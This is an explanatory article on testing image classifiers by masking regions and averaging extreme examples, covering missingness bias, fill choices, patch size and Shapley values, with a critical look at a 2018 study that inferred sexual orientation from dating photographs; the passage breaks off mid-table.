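# Finding out what an image classifier uses: masking parts of the picture, averaging its most confident examples, and the limits of both

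## How researchers question an image classifier they cannot read

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns pictures to categories. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Thoma, 2017) gives the example of a program that classifies pictures from a self-driving car's camera as "paved road", "unpaved road" or "no road". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted during training. Someone can print out every weight and still not know why a given picture got its label.

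Researchers therefore often treat a classifier as a black box, studying only its inputs and outputs. In one common test, they hide part of a picture and record how the output changes. In another, they collect the pictures with the most extreme outputs and average them into a single image. Both tests work on any classifier that returns a number. The best-known use of both is a disputed 2018 study of sexual orientation in dating photographs.

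### From a picture to a score

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), the paper usually cited for the hiding test, describes a network that passes pictures of this size through eight layers. The first layer has 96 filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, here 7 by 7 pixels, that the network moves across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the results, and the total is large where the picture matches the filter's pattern. The next layer applies its own filters to those totals, and so on. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures such as mesh, and the fourth to more specific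 things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs. The last filtering layer reduces the picture to 9,216 numbers, which the remaining layers turn into 1,000 probabilities, one for each class.

The list of numbers that a network computes from a picture on the way to its answer is an embedding. Researchers usually take it from the last layer before the "classification head", the part that produces the class scores, as Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) do in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*. The step from embedding to score is short. With two classes, and an embedding of n numbers e₁ to eₙ, the classifier computes a weighted sum

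z = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ + b

and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The result s is the score, which is 0.5 when z is 0, near 1 when z is large and positive, and near 0 when z is large and negative. With more than two classes, the network computes one weighted sum per class and rescales the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

Because this last step is so simple, researchers can replace it without changing the rest of the network. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, then kept its lower layers fixed and trained only a new final step on two other collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256. The retrained network beat the best results then published on both. Similarly, a researcher can take a network that somebody else built to tell faces apart, compute an embedding for each photograph,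 and train a small classifier on the embeddings to predict something else.

### Held-out pictures and the AUC

Training adjusts the network's weights until its scores agree with the labels on the training pictures. A network with millions of weights can reach that agreement partly by fitting accidental details, such as a smear on the lens in one picture or an unusual tablecloth in another, and its scores on those pictures are then a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. So researchers keep some pictures out of training and report results only on these held-out pictures. If pictures are scarce, they can split the collection into ten parts, train on nine, score the tenth, and repeat until every picture has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it. Photographs of the same person have to stay together, either all in training or all held out, because otherwise the classifier can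 get a held-out photograph right by recognising the person from a training photograph.

The studies of faces usually measure success by the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots correct detections against false alarms as the cut-off score changes. The area under it is the chance that a randomly drawn member of one class gets a higher score than a randomly drawn member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

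Take an imaginary classifier that scores photographs of restaurant tables for "breakfast" as against "dinner". Three held-out breakfasts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three held-out dinners score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one breakfast and one dinner:

| | Dinner, 0.6 | Dinner, 0.3 | Dinner, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast, 0.9 | right order | right order | right order |
| Breakfast, 0.7 | right order | right order | right order |
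| Breakfast, 0.4 | wrong order | right order | right order |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. The AUC differs from accuracy, which is the share of pictures the classifier labels correctly. With a cut-off at 0.5, the classifier mislabels the breakfast at 0.4 and the dinner at 0.6, so its accuracy is four out of six, or 67 per cent. The AUC also doesn't depend on how common each class is, because every comparison uses one picture from each.

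### Hiding part of the picture

The hiding test goes by the name of occlusion. Its core is one subtraction. For a picture x and a region R,

change(R) = s(x) − s(x with R replaced by a fill),

where the fill is whatever the researcher puts in place of the hidden pixels. If the breakfast score of a photograph is 0.90, and drops to 0.55 once a grey rectangle covers the window behind the table, the change for the window is 0.35. A positive value means that the region had been raising the score. A negative value means that it had been holding the score down. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) has the same subtraction and points out its chief convenience, that the researcher gets the answer without tampering with the model.

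Authors differ on which score to use in the subtraction. Many use the probability s, but Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity*, a documentation page for a software library, uses the raw class score, the counterpart of z above. The choice can matter a good deal, because the same drop in z can change the probability by very different amounts. If hiding a region lowers z from 6 to 4, the probability stays close to 1 and falls by less than 0.02. If z instead drops from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27.

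A researcher who has no particular region in mind can try them all in turn. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) sets the procedure out in four steps, which come down to these:

1. Move a patch across the picture by a fixed step, and save a masked copy at each position.
2. Run the original and all the masked copies through the classifier.
3. For each copy, subtract its score from the score of the original.
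4. Write each difference back onto the pixels that the patch had covered, and combine the values where patches overlapped.

The result is an occlusion map, which shows how much the score depends on each part of the picture. In step 4, the 2021 paper adds up the differences, while Captum, a widely used software library, averages them. When the patch positions overlap a lot, a sum favours the middle of the picture, because the patch covers a central pixel many times but a corner pixel only once.

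The researcher chooses the size of the patch and the length of the step. *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding* (2021) explains that the patch is rarely a single pixel because, although one could in theory blank the pixels one by one, in practice a single pixel has a negligible effect on the score. These choices also affect how much computation is needed. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses a patch of 29 by 29 pixels and moves it 3 pixels at a time over a picture of 224 by 224. This gives 66 positions in each direction, or 4,356 masked copies of one photograph. Moving the patch one pixel at a time would require 38,416 copies.

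The masked region does not have to be a square. A gravitational lens is a galaxy whose mass bends the light of a more distant one into arcs or a ring. The 2021 lens study therefore used ring-shaped masks, 5 pixels wide and at radii from 0 to 50 pixels, to measure how the score depended on distance from the centre. For faces, the natural regions to mask are the eyes, nose, mouth and hair.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists ways that earlier researchers had filled the removed part of a picture, including zeros, a default value such as grey, a blur, and new content from a generative model, a second network that invents something plausible for the gap. The paper brings 26 explanation methods under one scheme that defines each by three choices: how to remove part of the input, which behaviour of the model to track, and how to summarise the result. Plain occlusion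 sets the part to zero, tracks the prediction for a single picture, and removes one region at a time. The paper traces the reasoning behind removal to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", which compares two cases that are alike except in one circumstance.

#### Signed and absolute change

An occlusion map of one picture can distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. *Detecting gravitational lenses using machine learning* (2022) uses blue where hiding the pixels lowered the score for "lens" and red where hiding them raised it.

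A researcher who averages over many pictures must also choose whether to keep the sign of each change. Suppose the researcher hides the bread in two of the restaurant photographs. In one it is toast, and hiding it lowers the breakfast score by 0.1. In the other it is a dinner roll, and hiding it raises the breakfast score by 0.1. The signed average is 0, which makes bread look irrelevant, because a signed average measures whether a region pushes the score one way across the collection. If the researcher drops the signs before averaging, the result is 0.1, which gives the size of the effect but not its direction.

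#### The same model or a new one

The tests so far have been fixed-model tests, which change the pictures but leave the trained classifier as it is. The researcher can also run a retrained test, which involves masking every picture in the collection, training a new classifier on the masked pictures, and measuring how well it does on masked pictures held out from its training.

A well-known version of this technique, "remove and retrain", comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which used it to test methods meant to find the important pixels. The experimenters ranked the pixels of each picture by the importance the method assigned them, replaced the top share with the average colour value, trained a fresh network on the altered pictures, and recorded how far accuracy fell. They ran the training five times for each method and each amount of masking.

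According to *GANMEX* (2020), removing parts of the image without retraining measures one particular model, while retraining reveals more about the key features in the dataset. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) notes that a finding about the retrained network might not hold for the original, because their training histories differ substantially.

### Averaging the most extreme pictures

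The averaging test does nothing to the pictures that go into the classifier. The researcher uses the scores to choose among them:

1. Score a large set of held-out pictures.
2. Rank them by score.
3. Select the extremes, say the hundred highest and the hundred lowest.
4. Align the pictures in each group. For faces, software finds landmarks such as the pupils and the corners of the mouth, then shifts, turns and resizes each photograph until the landmarks fall in the same places.
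5. Average each group pixel by pixel.

This produces two composites, one for each end of the ranking, which the researcher compares by eye or by measurement. Step 5 takes the ordinary mean at each pixel. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in sixty of the hundred pictures and 50 in the other forty, its value in the composite is 140. Features that are in the same place in nearly all the pictures come out sharp, while those that appear in only some of them leave a faint trace or a blur.

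### Three questions that are easy to run together

After these tests, a researcher will want to know what this model responds to, what information the pictures contain, and why that information correlates with the label. The restaurant photographs show that these questions can have very different answers.

Suppose that hiding the window sharply lowers the breakfast score in most photographs, while hiding the plate hardly changes it. This shows that the model responds to the window, but not that the plates are uninformative. The researcher then blacks out everything except the plate in all the photographs and trains a new classifier, which reaches an AUC of 0.9 on held-out pictures. The plates therefore contain plenty of information about the meal, and the original classifier was making little use of it. The new classifier's success alone could not have shown that the original depended on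 windows.

The same division appears in the literature on attribution, which means dividing a prediction among its inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) works through two real applications and concludes that neither kind of answer is right in general, so the choice depends on the use. The answers differ when inputs are correlated. Suppose the restaurant classifier uses only the brightness of the window, and the lamp on the table is usually lit when the window is dark. An attribution that is true to the model gives the lamp no credit, while one that is true to the data credits both the window and the lamp, because a lit lamp is a sign of a dark window and so of dinner. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains in general why attributions that are true to the data share credit among correlated inputs.

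The window or the plate may go with the meal for different reasons. Eggs on the plate indicate breakfast only where custom makes them a breakfast food. A bright window may indicate breakfast because the sun is up, or because all the breakfast pictures came from one café with large windows and all the dinner pictures from a cellar restaurant. In the second case, the choice of restaurant would be a confound, a third factor that goes with both the picture and the label. The window would be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in this collection but isn't what anyone wanted the classifier to learn. With photographs of people, the possible reasons are anatomy, culture (grooming, for instance) and the way the picture was made.

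Occlusion cannot show whether bright windows went with breakfast because of the sun or because of the café. The pixels are the same under either explanation, so the scores, maps and AUC are too. Hiding the window is an intervention on the photograph, and the change in the score is its effect on the classifier's output, but no one has intervened on the meal or the choice of restaurant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly warns that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen set of reference inputs. These associations are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. To find out why bright windows went with breakfast, somebody would have to look up where the photographs came from or photograph breakfasts in the cellar.

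## Sliding a grey square over photographs, and what the grey itself does

Occlusion became a standard test after Zeiler and Fergus tried it in 2013 on their eight-layer ImageNet network. They wanted to know whether the network found the object in a picture or relied on the scene around it. Accuracy alone can't show which, because a network could label many dogs correctly from the lawns and sofas behind them.

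Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over each photograph, as described in the previous section. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the activity in one feature map, which is the grid of values that a single filter produces as it moves across its input. They chose the map in the last filtering layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

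They published the results for three photographs:

- A Pomeranian with a tennis ball. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the square hid the face but not the ball, the top class became "tennis ball". At most other positions it stayed "pomeranian".
- A car with lettering on it. The strongest feature map responded to the lettering, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel.
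- A scene with several objects, among them a dog and some faces. The strongest feature map responded to the faces, but the probability of the correct class dropped when the square covered the dog.

For the car and the mixed scene, the strongest response inside the network came from a different region than the one that mattered most for the answer. Zeiler and Fergus attributed this to the classifier using many feature maps at once. They also used the square to check their main invention, a way of drawing the pattern that a feature map responds to. Covering that pattern in the photograph sharply reduced the map's activity, which was good evidence that the drawings were accurate.

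"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" concluded that the network was locating objects and not just using the broad scene. The maps support this for the three photographs shown, but three are too few to show how often it holds across 1,000 classes. The switch from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball" also doesn't have to mean there was new evidence for the ball. The probabilities add up to 1, so when the probability of "pomeranian" falls, other classes gain, and "tennis ball" can come out on top.

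The sliding square is still used, although the network is now obsolete. The network took 12 days to train on a single graphics card, and entrants in the 2013 ImageNet competition had already beaten it, according to a footnote in the paper.

### Hiding the same part of five dogs' faces

The same paper contains an early test with parts of faces. Nobody had told the network that dogs have eyes and noses in a fixed arrangement, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether it had picked this up anyway. They drew five photographs of dogs facing the camera at random. They masked the left eye in all five, then the right eye, then the nose, and for comparison they masked random places on the dogs. For each photograph i, they subtracted the embedding of the masked picture from that of the original:

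εᵢ = xᵢ − x̃ᵢ

They kept only the sign of each number in εᵢ, which gave a list of rises and falls for each photograph. They then measured how much the lists disagreed:

Δ = Σ H(sign(εᵢ), sign(εⱼ)), summed over all pairs of different photographs i and j.

H is the Hamming distance, which counts the places where two lists differ. A low value means hiding the part changed the embedding in much the same direction for every dog. The published values are averages, so 0.067 means roughly 7 numbers in 100 changed in different directions.

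| Masked part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random places | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, masking an eye had a clearly more consistent effect than masking a random place. Masking the nose also seemed to have a more consistent effect, but its margin overlaps with the one for random places. By layer 7, the last before the class scores, the differences had almost disappeared. Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers are separating one breed from another.

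This test is better controlled than the three maps because it includes random masks, and a reaction to masking itself should affect all four rows. The numbers show that the fifth layer treats eyes consistently from dog to dog, at least in five photographs. But the calculation doesn't use class scores, so it can't measure how much the label depends on the eyes.

### What a black or grey patch does to the prediction

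Covering a dog's face with a grey square removes the face and also adds a grey square to the picture. Occlusion measures the combined effect of these changes on the classifier's score and cannot separate the two.

Grey was a reasonable choice because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from each picture before it entered the network. A square of roughly average colour therefore comes out close to zero, and a zero adds nothing to a weighted sum. But the pixels next to the square are not zero, so the square has edges and corners, which the second layer of this network responded to. Most networks also add constants to their sums, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* points out that this makes zero an arbitrary choice too. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues replaced the plain grey with random pixel values, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features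 in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

Missingness bias is the part of the change in the classifier's output that comes from the fill itself and not from the loss of what it hides. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* measures it by comparing two networks of similar size, ResNet-50 and ViT-S. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides filters across a picture. These filters need an unbroken grid, so the researchers had to paint missing patches black. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers combine the tokens and can take any number of them, so the researchers could leave a patch out of the input altogether.

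The experiment used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches, and removed more and more patches in three orders: at random, most relevant first, and least relevant first. The predictions were then examined in three ways.

With half of each picture blacked out, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread over the classes much as they were before the masking.

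They also counted how often the prediction changed. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so losing useful content is unlikely to be the main cause. The transformer kept its original prediction even after large parts of the picture were removed.

Finally, they used WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meaning, to check whether the new answers were at least close to the old ones. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the ResNet's new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones, while the transformer's were still related. Under different masks, the ResNet labelled one photograph of a flatworm as a jigsaw puzzle, a cliff dwelling and a crossword puzzle, which a photograph dotted with black squares does resemble. The transformer's worst answer for the same photograph was "sea slug".

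The effect was much the same when the researchers filled the patches with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each picture, or a random colour for each pixel, so grey is no safer than black. They also found the bias in four other convolutional networks, and when they masked irregular regions instead of squares.

#### Consequences for maps of importance

The researchers then tested how this affects LIME, a popular attribution method. LIME makes many copies of a picture (1,000 in this test), each with a random set of patches hidden. It then fits a weight to each patch so that the weights predict the class score from which patches are visible. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation.

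They ran LIME with eight fill colours, made by turning red, green and blue each fully on or off, and compared the top patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the explanations agreed little better than random lists of patches would. In a second test, they hid the top patches and counted how many predictions changed. The ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate whether the patches came from its own explanation, the explanations of two other networks, or a random list. For the transformer with dropped patches, removing those from its own explanation changed the most predictions, and removing random ones changed few.

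These results cast doubt on maps made from a convolutional network, but they come from heavy masking. LIME hides many patches at once, whereas a sliding square of 29 by 29 pixels covers less than 2 per cent of a photograph of 224 by 224. The bias from one such square should be much smaller, although the effect of hiding an ordinary region is small too. Training also matters. The researchers varied the training pictures only by cropping and mirroring them, so neither network had been trained on anything like a masked picture. When they retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out, it handled masked pictures much better.

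The comparison also changes both the type of network and the way of removing a patch. An appendix separates the two by blacking out patches for the transformer as well. The transformer still showed much less bias than the ResNet, and dropping the patches instead reduced the bias further, so only part of the transformer's advantage comes from dropping patches.

### Black patches on brain scans

Transformers are also affected when researchers paint patches black. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. In their opening example, the model correctly classifies the full scan as "tumor". When they black out patches that have no bearing on the diagnosis, the answer changes to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible.

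Across the collection, masking pushed the predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers didn't mask the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. Some of the scans already contained black patches, so a familiar colour is evidently not enough to make a fill neutral.

A one-sided shift like this makes irrelevant parts of a scan look important in an occlusion map. Suppose that any black patch lowers the tumour score by 0.1, whatever it covers, and that hiding the tumour lowers the score by another 0.4. The map then shows a drop of 0.5 at the tumour and 0.1 everywhere else, so even the empty corners of the scan look like weak evidence for a tumour. If the shift also depends on what surrounds the patch, it will vary across the map, and a reader may mistake the variation for anatomy.

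To put a number on the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on masked and on unmasked pictures. If q is the share of masked pictures that the model assigns to a class and p is the share of unmasked ones, the measure is

bias = Σ q log(q / p), summed over the classes.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the model classifies half the scans as healthy before masking and 80 per cent as healthy after it, the bias is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. If the shares don't change, the bias is 0. The measure depends only on totals, so if masking switched ten scans from healthy to tumour and ten others from tumour to healthy, the two errors would cancel.

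### Other ways to remove a region

A fill should remove what the region contained and leave a picture that looks ordinary. These aims conflict, because the most ordinary-looking way to fill a region that contained an eye is with another eye. Alternatives to a plain square balance the two aims differently.

**Blurring** a region keeps its average colour and avoids hard edges, but it removes the classifier's evidence only if that evidence lies in fine detail. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blurring reduced the ResNet's bias without removing it, and the researchers could still roughly tell what was in fully blurred pictures. What a person can still make out may also affect the score. If the restaurant classifier of the previous section relies on the brightness of the window, blurring the window leaves it just as bright, so the map will not show that dependence.

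**Averaging over plausible fills.** Instead of looking for one neutral fill, a researcher can try several and average the predictions. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed this idea for images under the name prediction difference analysis, building on a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The aim is to estimate what the classifier would answer if the region were unknown. For a region r, the rest of the picture x∖r, and a class c, the estimate is

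p(c | x∖r) = Σ p(r | x∖r) p(c | x∖r, r), summed over possible contents of r.

Each possible fill counts in proportion to how likely it is, given the rest of the picture. Nobody can run through every possible patch, so Zintgraf and colleagues drew ten samples for each position. They then compared the result with the original prediction on a scale of log odds, where the odds of a probability p are p / (1 − p):

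evidence(r) = log₂ odds(c | x) − log₂ odds(c | x∖r).

If the breakfast score is 0.90 for the full photograph and averages 0.75 over ten fills of the window, the odds fall from 9 to 3. The window therefore contributes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, in favour of breakfast. In one of their photographs, a cockatoo's face supported the label "cockatoo", while parts of its body counted against it. They suggest that those parts were most likely evidence for the second-ranked class, white wolf.

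It is hard to decide which fills are likely. The simple method copies the patch at the same position in other photographs, but this ignores the surroundings and can put a piece of sky in the middle of a saxophone. Zintgraf and colleagues instead drew each 10-by-10-pixel patch from a statistical model of how pixels vary with their neighbours, given the pixels around the patch in a 14-by-14 square. The resulting maps concentrated more closely on the object.

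A patch now scores highly on the map only if it matters to the classifier and is hard to predict from its surroundings. A patch of brown fur surrounded by more brown fur will get a low value however much the classifier depends on fur, because every sample replaces it with more fur. The method relies on an accurate model of likely patches, and it is slow. One photograph took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

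**Generated content.** A generative model can fill the gap with something more realistic, as in the 2019 work on generative fills mentioned in the previous section. This assumes that a realistic fill is also uninformative. But a good generator may draw a new eye where the old one was, so the score hardly changes and the eye looks unimportant. It may also add a new cue, such as a coffee cup where there was a wine glass. Sridhar and colleagues warn that such methods are complex and can introduce artefacts. Zintgraf and colleagues expected a better model of likely patches to give predictable pixels even lower importance scores, which they regarded as an improvement. That helps to measure what a region adds to its surroundings, but makes it harder to tell whether the classifier uses the region at all.

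**Dropping patches.** With a transformer, the researcher can delete tokens instead of choosing a fill. This needs access to the inside of the model, so it isn't strictly a black-box test, and it doesn't work for convolutional networks. The mask also has to follow the patch grid. When a region cut across a patch, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* dropped the whole patch, which removed somewhat more than intended. The main assumption is that the model's answer from fewer tokens is a fair one, which depends on the model and the data, as the chest X-ray results below suggest.

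**Recalibration.** Sridhar and colleagues leave the fill as it is and correct the output. Their method, MCal, takes the list z of raw class scores for a masked picture and replaces it with

z′ = Wz + b,

where W is a square table of weights and b a list of constants. They fit W and b on pairs of masked and unmasked pictures, so that the corrected answer for the masked picture agrees with the model's own answer for the unmasked one. With the four classes of the brain scans (three kinds of tumour and none), that means 20 numbers. The fitting problem has no false optima in which the search could get stuck, and it takes a few seconds. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each level.

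Their results for chest X-rays compare several of the remedies, including retraining on masked pictures, on the same measure:

| Treatment | Missingness bias |
|---|---|
| Black patches, no correction | 0.170 |
| Average colour in place of black | 0.097 |
| Transformer that ignores the hidden patches | 0.150 |
| Retraining on masked pictures | 0.027 |
| MCal | 0.009 |

Making the transformer ignore hidden patches worked very well on ImageNet photographs but barely helps here. Retraining beat MCal on the brain scans, and it typically beat MCal when MCal had to use the same correction for every level of masking. After calibration, LIME gave less weight to patches at the borders of the brain scans, where tumours are rare. This is consistent with the old weights having come partly from the black patches.

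However, Sridhar and colleagues fit the correction to reproduce the model's answer for the full picture, even when the mask covers the evidence. If a black patch hides the tumour, the correct response to the masked scan may well be "healthy", but the fitting still pushes the corrected answer towards "tumour". The correction can therefore remove some of the change that occlusion is meant to detect. It also needs the raw scores, which some commercial models don't provide. With many classes it can overfit, because W and b contain over a million numbers for 1,000 classes.

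For a classifier with a single raw score z, like the two-class classifier of the previous section, the correction simplifies to z′ = az + c. A sliding patch of constant size always hides the same share of the picture, so a and c are the same at every position. As long as a is positive, the correction can lower or stretch the whole map, but it cannot change which regions rank highest. It would correct the false 0.1 in the corners of the brain scan, but not the error from a square whose edges affect the score more over smooth skin than over hair.

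### How the size of the patch changes the map

Zintgraf and colleagues applied their method to the same photographs with patches of different sizes. They were surprised that even a single pixel had a measurable effect. But in the single-pixel maps, it was hard to tell which areas counted for the class and which against. Larger patches gave smoother maps, and very large ones gave a blur. They settled on 10 by 10 pixels for photographs.

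Some of the blur comes from the patch's size. Suppose a classifier depends on only one pixel. A patch k pixels wide, moved one pixel at a time, changes the score whenever it covers that pixel, and the map assigns the change to everything under the patch. The single pixel becomes a spot 2k − 1 pixels wide, strongest in the middle. A 10-pixel patch produces a 19-pixel spot, and a 56-pixel patch produces a 111-pixel spot, about half the width of a 224-pixel photograph. On a face, a spot that size could cover an eye, the nose and part of the mouth.

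Patches can also be too small. If the evidence is a whole loaf of bread, hiding one slice may hardly change the score because most of the loaf is still visible. The score may also hardly change when two separate regions carry the same information and the patch covers only one of them. Large-patch maps are therefore more than smoothed versions of small-patch maps. Zintgraf and colleagues note that their maps at different sizes were not simple averages of one another, and that they had to remove several pixels together to get their results.

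Patch size also affects the missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* repeated its test with patches 14, 28, 32 and 56 pixels wide and found the bias in the ResNet at every size, though it was weaker for very large patches. One likely reason is that large patches have less edge for the area they hide. Covering half of a 224-pixel photograph takes 128 patches of 14 pixels, with up to 7,168 pixels of artificial edge, but only 8 patches of 56 pixels, with at most 1,792. Choosing small patches to get a sharper map therefore adds more artificial edge for each pixel hidden.

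The best size also depends on the pictures. Zintgraf and colleagues used blocks only 3 units wide for three-dimensional brain scans of people with and without HIV. They showed that the highlighted areas changed with block size, and suggested that clinicians should be able to change it while looking at a scan. They also said they were not claiming that these maps were medically valid. The classifier behind the maps was right 69.3 per cent of the time on equal numbers of patients and healthy people.

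## Masking dating photographs to see which parts of the face matter

The best-known use of a sliding mask on human faces is in Wang and Kosinski's *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (2018). The two Stanford University researchers trained a classifier to tell gay from heterosexual users of a dating website by their photographs. They then masked small squares of the photographs to find out which parts the classifier relied on.

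### From dating profiles to a score

The collection held 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white people in the United States. Wang and Kosinski used the profiles to label people as gay if they were looking for partners of the same sex and heterosexual if they were looking for partners of the opposite sex. They left out bisexual people. They also removed some users at random to even out the ages and sizes of the groups, a step that critics later challenged in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*.

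The users had chosen the photographs themselves. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, Wang and Kosinski counted this as a strength because such pictures make the test closer to real use. But lighting, camera angle and grooming also vary from person to person in these pictures, and may vary with sexual orientation.

Wang and Kosinski cropped each photograph to the face and passed it through VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had built to recognise people. VGG-Face learned from a million pictures of 2,622 celebrities, according to *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019), a master's thesis that repeats the procedure on new photographs. Without its last layer, the network turns a face of 224 by 224 pixels into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Wang and Kosinski compressed these to 500 by singular value decomposition, which produces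 a smaller set of weighted sums that keep as much of the variation as possible. They left VGG-Face unchanged and used the dating photographs to train only the final step, a logistic regression, which is the weighted sum and score described in the first section. They trained separate classifiers for men and women.

The AUC on held-out photographs was well above guessing, and above the results of human judges who saw the same pictures:

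| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photograph per person | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Classifier, five photographs per person | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The comparison between the classifier and the judges was unequal, because only the classifier had learned from thousands of labelled photographs from the same website. The gain from using five photographs should also be interpreted with care, because combining scores reduces the effect of chance features, such as a shadow in one picture, but not of habits. If a man wears glasses in all five photographs, or always holds the phone at the same height, the classifier gets the same cue each time.

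An AUC of 0.91 also doesn't mean that 91 per cent of the people the classifier picks out are gay. Kosinski and Wang's *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in 2022, gives the example of a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Among the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 are gay. Among the top ten, nine are.

### A small square in 1,024 positions

The masking test is Study 1b of the 2018 article. For each gender, Wang and Kosinski took 100 photographs, aligned so that the eyes, nose and mouth fell in roughly the same places. They moved a mask of 7 by 7 pixels across each one in steps of its own width. A picture of 224 pixels has room for 32 squares in each direction, which makes 1,024 positions without overlap, and 102,400 masked copies for each gender. The value of the map at position r is the mean absolute change:

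map(r) = (1/100) Σ |s(xᵢ) − s(xᵢ with r masked)|, summed over the 100 photographs.

They then smoothed the map and coloured it from blue, for little change, to red, for a large one.

For men, the most sensitive regions were the nose, eyes, eyebrows, cheeks, hairline and chin. For women, they were the nose, the corners of the mouth, the hair and the neckline. Wang and Kosinski concluded that the classifier relied on the face and ignored the background. In their *Author Note*, they respond to the charge that the classifier had picked up something unrelated to faces, writing that the maps "clearly show that the classifier focused on facial areas".

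This is fair for the red regions. If the score had depended mainly on a bookshelf in one corner of the picture, masking that corner would very probably have shown it. But the crop had already removed most of the background, so the classifier had little left to ignore. Hair and neckline also aren't facial structure. The same note describes the network as trained to focus on features that people can't easily alter, but a neckline changes with the shirt.

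Averaging over 100 faces favours cues that sit in the same place on everybody. If five of the 100 men wear an earring, and masking it changes each of their scores by 0.2, the earring adds only 0.01 to the map. Taking absolute values before averaging can instead exaggerate a region's importance. If the edges of the mask raise the score by 0.01 in half of the photographs and lower it by 0.01 in the other half, the changes don't cancel, and the region gets a value of 0.01 on the map even if its content has no effect.

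### When both eyes carry the same cue

The maps were not symmetrical, although faces nearly are. Wang and Kosinski attribute this to redundancy, since the classifier may use only one of a pair of features, such as the eyes. That is plausible, and it limits what readers can conclude from the blue regions, because the unused eye may be as informative as the other.

Masking one region at a time can miss the importance of both eyes when they provide the same cue. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 if either eye shows the cue and 0.1 if neither does. In a photograph where both eyes show it, masking either eye alone leaves the score at 0.9, but masking both lowers it to 0.1. The resulting map is blank at both eyes, although they account for the whole difference of 0.8.

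One common remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Applied to a picture, it works like this. Start with all the regions hidden, reveal them one by one, and credit each region with the change in the score at the moment of its appearance. Repeat this for every possible order and average the credits. With n regions, and v(S) for the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, the Shapley value of region i is

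φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i.

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions of S come before i. With two eyes, there are two orders. If the left eye comes first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, so it gets a value of 0.8 and the right eye gets 0. In the other order, the right eye gets 0.8 and the left eye gets 0. Each eye's average is therefore 0.4, and the two averages add up to the total increase of 0.8.

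Shapley values have a blind spot of their own, which shows up when the rule changes:

| The score is 0.9 if | Drop, left eye masked | Drop, right eye masked | Drop, both masked | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| either eye shows the cue | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
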